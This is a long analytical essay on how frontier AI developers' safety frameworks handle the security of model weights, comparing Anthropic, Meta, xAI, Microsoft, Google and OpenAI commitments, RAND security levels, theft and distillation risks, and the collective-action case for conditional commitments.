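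The policy was always open to revision, which is a possible defence of the change. Anthropic calls it a "living document" and says it always intended it to be one. But Anthropic also acknowledges in version 3.4 that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The old rule was therefore unconditional while it lasted, and people who relied on it may have focused on that and overlooked that Anthropic could revise it.

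Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, defends it on different grounds. According to Zvi, Karnofsky thinks that making specific commitments was itself a mistake and that aspirational goals are better. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

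Anthropic's record partly supports Karnofsky. The company put ASL-3 protections in place under the old policy, but it also narrowed the security standard days before the first model needed it. A rule that a company rewrites as the deadline approaches may produce less security than an ambitious target that it reports on honestly. However, Anthropic can also revise a public goal, and missing one doesn't stop a release. Under the old rule, the company at least had to amend its text in public when it wanted to exclude an attacker from the standard.

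GovAI credits the earlier frameworks with serving as a foundation for legislation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The specific commitments may therefore have continued to affect other companies after Anthropic itself stopped adhering to them.

In a second post on the rewrite, Zvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that the company has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. Anthropic concedes part of this, noting that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It says third parties should ultimately judge such arguments for every relevant developer. Until they do, the criticism is valid for the column of industry recommendations, but it is less fair to the reporting duties, which have dates and required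 contents.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological content, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These actions are good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but they don't answer the complaint about the policy, because a company that holds back one model by choice remains free to release the next. Version 3.1 had already clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which also leaves the decision to the company.

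### The automated research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic had long expected its models to reach the lowest threshold in the table, and it treats its most powerful models as capable of helping novices with known chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's research threshold, AI R&D-4, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

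Anthropic then changed the definition of the new threshold twice. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) offered two alternatives. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company would "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. For the second alternative, version 3.4, from July, also requires progress at twice the fastest extended rate seen without that help, and further acceleration must seem likely rather than merely possible. This wording is harder to satisfy, but Anthropic reasonably wanted to exclude cases where AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

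The threshold nevertheless seems to have been crossed within months. On 5 November, METR published an analysis based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That comparison differs from the policy's test, but on 10 November Anthropic updated its stock market listing documents to say that the threshold should be considered met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article relaying a Gizmodo report. Eight days earlier, the company had warned only that it might be getting close. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a similar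 Financial Times report that Anthropic has activated part of its policy.

If these second-hand accounts are right, Anthropic based the decision at least partly on what it expects from its next generations of models. The word "expect" in the definition allows this, which makes sense for security because protections take time to build.

The Roadmap was running behind that schedule. Anthropic had thought such capabilities plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. In mid-November 2026, the target date for "eyes on everything" was more than six weeks away, and the one for levelling up was more than seven months away. The table gives no deadline for Anthropic's plans and the goals are not commitments, so Anthropic had not broken a rule. It had reached the point at which it advises every frontier developer to have security at about SL4, but it had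 not promised that level itself.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how well it meets the policy and new steps to strengthen security. The next Risk Report should be more specific about the weights. Because Anthropic has crossed the threshold, the report must discuss whether the company believes it meets the industry recommendation, and therefore whether its security is close to SL4.

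## What other developers require and recommend

The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that in all three detailed frameworks that then existed, developers committed to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 edition cover weight security, but they no longer share this pattern. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, 7 April 2026) increases protection as the danger rises but does not name a class of attacker. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026, effective 30 June) names attackers but does not link protection to danger.

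The table compares them with the 2025 wording of Microsoft and Amazon.

| Developer | Trigger | Protection for the weights | Attackers | If the protection is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Start "protocols for heightened access controls", as far as practicable | "Internal and external threat actors" | No deployment; development continues only if the risks are acceptable |
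| Meta, High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Start the same protocols and add security protections | As above | No deployment |
| xAI | None; the measures apply generally | Keep a documented "Security Goal"; encrypt weights, restrict access, monitor transfers | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors | No specific consequence; xAI proceeds only if it finds the overall risk acceptable |
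| Microsoft (2025) | A High or Critical risk rating | Stronger measures, with "examples of requirements" | At High, most cybercrime groups and insiders | A pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| Amazon (2025) | A finding that the model has reached a threshold | Security measures against unauthorised access | Anyone without authorised access | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |

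### Protection tied to a threshold

Meta rates each frontier model as Critical, High, or moderate or lower, based on what the model could do without safeguards. The rating determines the security measures that "must be implemented before the model can be considered for deployment". Meta's rule for High models therefore has a defined trigger, a firm verb ("must") and a consequence, which are most of the features of a mandatory measure.

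Meta's rule requires it to "initiate protocols" but does not say what they must achieve. For example, cutting the number of employees who can reach the weights from 500 to 400 would count as heightening access controls. Meta also promises a "baseline of controls" against theft and tampering but does not list them. Read literally, that promise covers only models that Meta releases, so it might not cover a model kept for internal use.

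The wording is also softer for the more dangerous models. At High, the protections are meant "to prevent their tampering or exfiltration", but at Critical, Meta adds "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The technical condition is reasonable, since it may be impossible to stop a top-priority state operation. The commercial condition would let Meta reject an effective measure because it would slow down a product, and Meta alone judges what is practicable.

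For chemical and biological weapons, Meta rates a model Critical partly based on whether it could contribute to an attack before full deployment, including after someone steals its weights. Considering theft is sensible, but it makes the High and Critical ratings harder to tell apart, because a thief who stole a High model could also remove its safeguards and use it for an attack. Meta presumably has to judge how likely a theft is before it can decide which rating applies.

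Under Amazon's clause, a late evaluation delays the protection. Meta partly addresses this problem for cyberattacks by provisionally rating a model High if it does well on simple hacking exercises, until it has been tested on harder ones. Meta blocks deployment in the meantime, and the provisional rating should also start the security protocols.

### Named attackers without a threshold

xAI promises to "maintain a documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to stop, and to review it at least once a year. The list of attackers is ambitious. It includes state-sponsored actors, whom Google leaves out of Security Level 2+, and insiders, many of whom Anthropic excluded from its ASL-3 standard in 2025.

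However, xAI promises in this clause only to keep a document, not to publish the goal or show that its defences meet it. "State-sponsored" is also broad, since it covers both OC4 and OC5 on RAND's scale.

xAI is more specific about its current practices. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. It supports this with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These give an auditor something definite to check. But passing such an audit would not show that xAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because the auditor checks whether the company's chosen controls operate and does not try to steal the weights.

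xAI's protections have no capability trigger, so they do not depend on a test that might come too late. But the clause does not require xAI to strengthen them as its models improve. If a future version of Grok, its main model, could do the work of a whole research team, xAI could protect it exactly as it protects the current version and still comply.

xAI also treats distillation as a security problem. In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a new model to imitate them. xAI says it has measures against the large-scale extraction of reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering, because these let a rival reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. Someone who distils a model never touches its weights, so encryption and access controls do not help. Few of the other clauses on weight security would catch this.

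Microsoft's 2025 framework came closest to the pattern METR had described. For a model rated High, Microsoft promised security against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is nearly the goal of RAND's SL3, but it gave only examples of the measures it would use. Microsoft can therefore choose its measures, and an auditor can still check them against a stated goal. Meta's clause specifies neither the measures nor the goal.

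Microsoft replaced that text in February with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes the company's approach as built on "full-stack security" with comprehensive protections for key assets. Microsoft aims to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, without imposing requirements on weaker ones, and expects to revise the framework significantly over time. The 2025 promise about cybercrime groups therefore shows what Microsoft once considered appropriate, but it may no longer bind the company.

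### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

The consequences of inadequate protection have changed most at Meta. In the previous version of its framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta promised to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a Critical model. The new version keeps that sentence but omits the words about stopping. Meta discloses in its change log that it changed the label for Critical from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the label for High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

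The old rule was less absolute than its label suggests, since it too applied only when mitigation failed. Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach. A model used to qualify if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor. Now it generally qualifies if it would "substantially contribute", or be a material factor. The rule should therefore cover more models, though it now requires less of Meta.

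In the text below its table, Meta nearly restores the requirement to stop development. It says the security a Critical model needs, including strict limits on who can reach the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need broader access. Meta will continue only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If both statements hold, development of a Critical model has to pause at least until those safeguards are ready. The table is less strict, requiring only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". If the two conflicted, a company under commercial pressure would have an obvious reason to follow the table.

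xAI's consequence is firm in form. It "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The word "only" makes this stricter than Google's acceptance rule, which does not say what happens when its conditions fail. But xAI doesn't make adequate weight security a separate condition. If it fell short of its Security Goal, it would have to stop only if it also concluded that the overall risk had become unacceptable. xAI says that it reviews "risk tiers" when it decides this, but it doesn't define them in its rule on acceptable risk, so an outsider cannot predict the answer.

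### When the developer plans to publish the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, security matters only before the release. It still matters a good deal then, because the developer can cancel the release if the final tests show that the model is dangerous, but canceling achieves little if someone has already stolen the weights.

Meta may train test versions of a model that never refuse a request. When it is considering an open release, it also gives a model extra training in dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Such versions could be more useful to an attacker than the published model, so Meta would need to guard or delete them even after the release.

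Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its standards apply to both open and closed models. The tests differ because attackers can do more with an open model. Meta considers people who try to get around a model's refusals with clever prompts and, for open models, also people who train the model further.

The same model can therefore be acceptable on Meta's servers and too dangerous to publish. Meta's first cyber test measures how often the model solves simple hacking exercises at least once in ten attempts. If the rate is below 75% in every category, the model is rated moderate or lower for that type of deployment. Suppose a model scores 70% in its ordinary form and 80% after extra training on hacking. Under this test, Meta could offer it as a closed product straight away. An open release would be provisionally High, and Meta would have to delay it until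 the model had gone through the harder tests.

The framework should stop an open release once a model reaches the High threshold. Meta deploys a High model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the usual safeguards as easily as someone who steals them, so a High model should stay closed unless Meta finds safeguards that can't be removed this way. According to a commentary on the previous version, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Meta was already mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

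This conclusion was easier to reach under the old label, "Do not release". It now depends on how strictly Meta tests its safeguards, and one of Meta's example tests is not very strict. For a set of questions related to biological weapons, the criteria include safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% under each of a typical range of attacks, so a model could meet them while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them where the model or the type of deployment increases the risk. An open release is a strong case for raising them, because Meta cannot recall published weights.

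Meta's first model under the new framework avoided the problem. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Muse Spark would be proprietary, unlike the company's open Llama models, although Mark Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", Meta's own assistant. That conclusion does not cover an open release of the same model, and Meta's framework requires the company to update the report if it moves a model from closed to open.

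xAI has published weights too. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported that Musk planned to follow Grok 2.5 with Grok 3 about six months later. Publishing older models after a delay gives a developer time to learn how people misuse them while it can still intervene, though it also has to guard the weights for longer. xAI's framework applies the same general test of acceptable risk to every release and does not set a threshold at which the company would keep weights private.

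### Developers without a framework or a security clause

Six original Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in December 2025. Four of them had not published a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The list names two later signatories that had not published one either, 01.AI and MiniMax, which are Chinese, like Zhipu. The list covers only signatories, so it leaves out any developer that never signed, even one with no framework.

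METR leaves the other two, IBM and Samsung, off its main list because neither had published what it counts as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Naver has a framework that METR counts, but it includes no security measures for model weights.

Mistral and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, so a missing security clause makes little difference for those models. The missing capability thresholds are more serious, because outsiders do not know which capabilities would lead either company to withhold a model's weights, or whether it tests for them before publishing the weights.

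## Why a given capability is said to need a given security level

Version 3.1 of Google's framework recommends security levels for particular capabilities and explains each recommendation in a few sentences. The 2024 version assigned no levels, and *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary from that time, criticized that version, saying it "contains no risk modeling". Readers of version 3.1 can test each step of Google's reasoning and see which recommendation would change if that step were wrong.

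### The matching argument for CBRN weapons

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Google starts from the possible damage. Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a theft or leak of the weights "could be highly damaging". Google nevertheless recommends only Security Level 2+, for the following reason:

1. The people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources.
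2. Such people are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of OC3, the class of attacker that covers crime syndicates and insiders.
3. Security below level 3 is therefore enough.

Google argues that the security level should match the abilities of the people who would misuse the model. This argument works only if the people who steal the weights are also the people who use them, an assumption Google does not state.

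The first premise is plausible for known weapons, because a state weapons programme already employs specialists and so gains less from the model than a novice does. But Google has only one critical threshold for CBRN weapons, and it is a minimum, so a much stronger model that could help a professional team design a new pathogen would meet the same threshold and get the same recommendation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs known weapons with precautions against opportunistic theft, and novel weapons with roughly SL4. Its example of a team seeking a novel weapon is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. That budget lies between the upper limits for OC3 ($1 million) and OC4 ($10 million), so the matching argument also leads to a higher level for novel weapons.

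The second premise has a gap, because OC3 includes the developer's own staff. An extremist with little money could not hire ten experienced hackers, but could take a job at an AI company or befriend someone who works there. Google says that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. But it says this in its section on deployment, and an employee misusing a model on the company's servers is a different problem from an employee stealing the weights.

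The argument also doesn't quite fit the recommendation. If OC3 thieves were not a concern, SL2 would be enough. But the measures that turn SL2 into 2+ are meant for insiders and well-resourced criminals, who make up OC3. Nevo had criticised the earlier SL2 recommendation for leaving out these attackers. Google then raised the level, but didn't explain in its rationale why the extra measures are needed.

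### Thieves who pass the weights on

The best explanation is that whoever steals the weights may pass them on. A crime syndicate with no interest in biological weapons could sell the weights to a group that wants such weapons, and a resentful employee could post them online. A novice would then have the model without having hacked anything, so novices' lack of hacking skill would no longer matter.

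Google mentions leaks as a danger but doesn't discuss whether a capable thief might pass the weights on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar trade in stolen research ideas, which a thief might sell to a buyer with more resources. Weights are easier than research ideas to pass to buyers with fewer resources, because they provide "immediate, deployable capability" without further research.

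A defender of the matching argument could reply that the most capable thieves have good reasons not to share what they steal. A state that publishes a stolen model loses its advantage over rivals, reveals the theft and arms terrorists who may also attack that state. Anyone who receives the weights also needs enough chips to run a very large model.

This reply is fairly convincing for states, although a state may secure its stolen copy badly and lose it to someone else. It is much weaker for OC3 attackers, since criminals often steal data to sell it and a disgruntled employee may want publicity. The leak objection is therefore a strong argument for SL3, which is meant to stop OC3 attackers, but a weaker one for SL4.

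Under Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons, a developer must rule out added danger from small teams "via theft of model weights". Read literally, that phrase includes weights that someone else stole and then leaked. To make the argument properly, a developer would have to estimate how often capable thieves pass on what they take, and precautions against opportunistic theft would probably not be enough.

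### Defence and adaptation after a theft

Google recommends level 2+ for cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, which would call for at least level 4 under the matching argument used for CBRN. But it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft, so the costs of higher security are probably not justified.

The cyber and biological risks from a stolen model differ because the developer still has the original and can use it to find the software flaws that the thief would exploit. Each flaw that a software maker fixes makes the stolen copy less useful, whereas nobody can distribute a fix for a new pathogen in the same way.

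Nevo points out that attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. Educated Guesswork (2026), a technology blog, judged in a July working draft that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to for some time.

There is some evidence that defenders can move quickly. Nevo cites a rise from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024 in the share of companies using AI-powered cybersecurity management. But adopting such a system does not mean that a company has fixed its old software. Google's argument depends on how long adaptation takes, and Google gives no estimate.

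Google argues that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself. A campaign to change people's beliefs over several months would give journalists, online platforms and governments time to respond. However, slow harm is easier to miss, and the developer could not monitor conversations with a stolen copy of the model. Google doesn't say which social defences it means, though it calls the whole threshold exploratory.

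### Why research automation gets the highest level

Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. A thief could use it to develop more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it. Google stops at level 3 because it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Someone who steals only the weights does not get the research tools, the computing clusters or the staff.

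How much protection this provides depends on the thief. A criminal gang has no AI research programme, so the weights would not help it do much research. A rival company or a state programme may already have everything except the better model, and these actors also have the most to gain from stealing it. Some of the missing tools are software, which a thief might copy along with the weights.

If Google applied its CBRN argument here, it would probably recommend security above level 3, because organisations with many chips and skilled researchers would benefit most from a stolen research model, and some of them can mount OC4 or OC5 operations.

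Google warns that full automation could let anyone with "adequate computational resources" quickly reach capabilities far beyond those in its other thresholds, and that there might be no effective defence against rapidly improving AI. The adaptation it relies on for cyberattacks and manipulation might come too late, so Google recommends level 4 despite the drawbacks.

Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 at this point. It is concerned about automated research in AI and in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but it tests AI research first. Faster AI research could improve models so much that the dangers in all the other fields develop very quickly.

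### The case for SL5

SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading states. A model that automates AI research could be valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority, which would put the operation in OC5. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that training runs will soon cost more. A state willing to spend that much to damage centrifuges might well spend as much to obtain a leading AI model.

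The website AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, calls SL3 and SL4 "very inadequate" for models that greatly accelerate research. Its main argument is that a developer with a secure lead can slow down to make its models safer, but if rivals can immediately steal each new model, any delay lets them overtake it.

AI Lab Watch considers models that make a company's employees ten times faster. It expects such models to speed up overall AI progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. This somewhat weakens the case for SL5, since a thief with few chips would gain less from the model.

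In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues expect that once AI can automate research, a model's economic value will come increasingly from internal research rather than from customers. This would remove a major practical obstacle to SL5, because a model used only for internal research doesn't need a connection to customers.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that once rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible, developers should prevent both people and AI systems from stealing their "critical AI software". It does not name a security level for this, but few defences short of SL5 could plausibly prevent such theft by a determined state.

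The strongest objections to SL5 concern feasibility and cost. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. Respondents largely agreed that AI companies would need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that it would take more than six months even with top-priority support. They also strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If they were right on all these points, SL5 would be badly needed and hard to reach in time.

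AI Lab Watch recommended that companies prepare to switch to SL5 quickly, but did not ask them to operate at SL5 immediately. It recommended starting with work that AI will not speed up much. It thought that preparing in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

### What strong security costs

Google cites harm to innovation in four of its five rationales, all except the one for CBRN weapons, but doesn't give a figure or a source for it in any of them.

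Security measures can slow research. Brundage explains that some employees will find it harder to contribute if fewer of them can access the weights. If a company divides up information about its models, fewer people will work on each problem. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. He says that a company in close competition could not accept a measure that slowed its research by half, but that most measures have a much smaller effect.

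Brundage also gives a reason to expect weight security to be less burdensome than other kinds. Almost no uses of a model, even by the developer's own researchers, require direct access to the weights, so a company can let people run and modify the model through a restricted interface. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that securing research ideas will conflict with productivity more than securing weights, because ideas are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories.

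Experts generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it was costly. They disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost for a particular organisation. For research ideas, the first two security levels impose little burden, and the constraints become noticeable at level 3.

All of this evidence is expert judgement. It gives good reason to believe that SL4 and SL5 would slow research, but it does not show by how much, and none of these works measures the slowdown at a company that has adopted these levels. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated research environments partly to measure lost productivity, so better evidence may become available.

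Security measures may also become less burdensome over time. Brundage gives the example of single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and is safer and more convenient than separate passwords. He wants governments to fund shared tools for protecting model weights so that each company doesn't have to develop its own.

Developers may also give too much weight to the costs of security because they bear most of them, while the public bears much of the harm from a theft. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants hidden access in an AI system for use in wartime. This would not affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has too little reason to pay to prevent it.

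### A worked example with invented figures

RAND describes only in words how likely a level is to stop an attack. Dean defines each level numerically, as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. This still leaves considerable risk over a year, since six independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one theft.

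This example, with invented figures, shows how such probabilities could determine whether stronger security is worthwhile. Suppose a model could help novices make a biological weapon, and its weights would cause an expected $20 billion of harm if they spread widely. Suppose also that criminals and insiders who steal the weights pass them on half the time, and states do so one time in twenty.

| Security | Annual chance of theft by criminals or insiders | Annual chance of theft by a state | Annual chance that the weights spread | Expected annual harm |
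|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 10% | 20% | 6% | $1.2 billion |
| SL3 | 1% | 20% | 1.5% | $300 million |
| SL4 | 1% | 5% | 0.75% | $150 million |

At SL2, criminals and insiders contribute 10% × 0.5, or 5%, to the chance that the weights spread, and states contribute 20% × 0.05, or 1%. The total is 6%, ignoring the small chance that both happen in the same year.

Moving from SL2 to SL4 prevents $1.05 billion of expected harm a year. If the move costs $600 million a year, including the cost of slower research, it is worthwhile for society. But moving only to SL3 prevents $900 million of that harm. The step from SL3 to SL4 prevents only the other $150 million, so it is a poor investment if it accounts for $400 million of the cost.

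A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm might reach a different conclusion. SL4 would save it $105 million a year compared with SL2, far less than the $600 million cost, so it would have a financial reason to stay at SL2 even though the public would benefit from stronger security.

The result also depends heavily on whether thieves share what they steal. If they never did, the expected harm would be zero at every security level, and Google's CBRN argument in effect assumes this. If states shared half the time, as criminals do, moving from SL3 to SL4 would prevent $1.5 billion of harm a year.

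A state that stole a model that automates AI research could cause the harm without sharing the weights. If every theft by a state caused $20 billion of harm, moving from SL3 to SL4 would prevent $3 billion of harm a year, twenty times as much as in the original example. This is the basic reason for recommending a higher security level for models that automate research than for models that help novices.

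### Attackers with AI tools

These calculations treat the ability of each class of attacker as fixed. RAND defined the classes in 2024 by the attackers' staff, time, budget and access, but AI is changing what an attacker can do with a given budget. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable.

OpenAI published some of the best evidence for this in September 2026. Its Astra model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment, it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an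 ordinary user account full control.

RAND's list of attack methods distinguishes between finding individual unknown flaws and having access to them at scale. A small group with a model like Astra might be able to go from finding individual flaws to having access to them at scale. This would weaken Google's premise that people with few resources cannot mount an OC3 theft.

Security levels defined by RAND's 2024 list of measures may now be too weak to stop the same criminals. If a developer instead defines a level by the attacker it should stop, as Google does, the level remains useful, but the developer needs stronger defences to meet it.

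However, OpenAI's V8 results came from a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. The targets were a browser and an operating system, not a defended data centre, and a software flaw does not by itself get an attacker past a physical limit on outgoing data. Defenders can also use similar models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. AI may therefore make physical limits on outgoing data more important without making the whole scale obsolete.

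### Distillation and stolen research ideas

Even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original model's outputs. Brundage says this is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, since customers pay for the outputs.

He also thinks people sometimes overstate the danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model performed worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek had partly distilled it from OpenAI's o1. He had not seen conclusive evidence of such distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute more of DeepSeek's success to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models. They report that its models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power.

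Distillation is probably a less serious threat for dangerous knowledge than for general ability. A rival can learn only from the answers that the original model gives, and a well-protected model refuses most requests for help with weapons. Someone who has the weights, however, can train those refusals away. Outsiders can collect the outputs of a model used only internally if they get into the company's systems. Thiergart and colleagues therefore include outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect.

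Research ideas are much harder to contain than model weights. Dean compares leaking about 1 kilobyte of important ideas in a month with copying 2 terabytes of weights. He describes the difference as about a millionfold, though these figures imply about two billionfold. A limit on outgoing data that stops the theft of weights would still let a kilobyte through, and an employee could also just remember the ideas. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get valuable ideas.

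Stolen ideas can also remain useful for longer than a stolen model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can apply a new method to several generations of models, but still needs chips, data, skilled engineers and time to train a model.

Brundage concludes that protecting most research ideas would cost too much, but that protecting the weights of the most capable models is worthwhile. Ideas matter mainly because they help people produce better weights or use them more effectively, and doing either requires computing hardware, which is easier to control.

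This reasoning is strongest for biological weapons. Novices cannot train a frontier model from stolen ideas, so keeping the weights secure denies them most of what they need. The reasoning is weaker for automated research, where the likely thieves are states and large companies that can train their own models. SL4 or SL5 security would delay these rivals, but if the ideas leaked, the delay might last only as long as it took them to train a similar model.

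## Whether one company should bind itself when its rivals do not

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all make some of their protections depend on what other developers do. All three reason that one company's caution achieves little if its rivals are careless. This argument rests on two claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### The collective-action argument

A collective-action problem arises when everyone in a group would benefit from cooperating, but anyone who cooperates alone loses out. Anthropic applies the idea to AI as follows:

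1. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on many developers, not just one.
2. If a careful developer pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. It should therefore promise only what it can achieve regardless of its rivals, and recommend the rest to the whole industry.

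Anthropic says that the situation in step 2 has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for, so the argument depends partly on a forecast.

GovAI reports a second justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so might have required it to pause. This problem would exist even without competitors, since any company dislikes a finding that stops its work.

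Anthropic describes its old policy as applying whatever its rivals did, but GovAI points out that the policy always had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

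GovAI concludes that Anthropic's rewritten framework starts with weaker protections and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead, whereas the earlier version started with strong protections that Anthropic could lower if its rivals fell short. The starting point matters most when nobody knows how well the rivals are protected.

### How the three companies apply it

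Google makes the broadest claim, that adopting certain protections would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It repeats the condition for security level 4, which "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google does not say what it will do if other companies do not adopt these protections. Since its recommended levels are already optional, the condition mainly gives it a reason to adopt weaker protections.

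OpenAI deals with rivals in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. The section applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
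- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The three conditions make the clause narrower than this description, but it is also broader because it can apply even if the rival has released nothing. It is unclear whether OpenAI could use the clause to weaken the security of its weights, because the next section of the framework counts security controls as safeguards, while the table of thresholds lists the two separately.

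OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly under section 4.2, where its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions do not apply there, although OpenAI promises elsewhere to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

Anthropic sets out its duties in Appendix A of its policy.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
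|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are strong on safety | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
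| A competitor has a better measure | There is strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |

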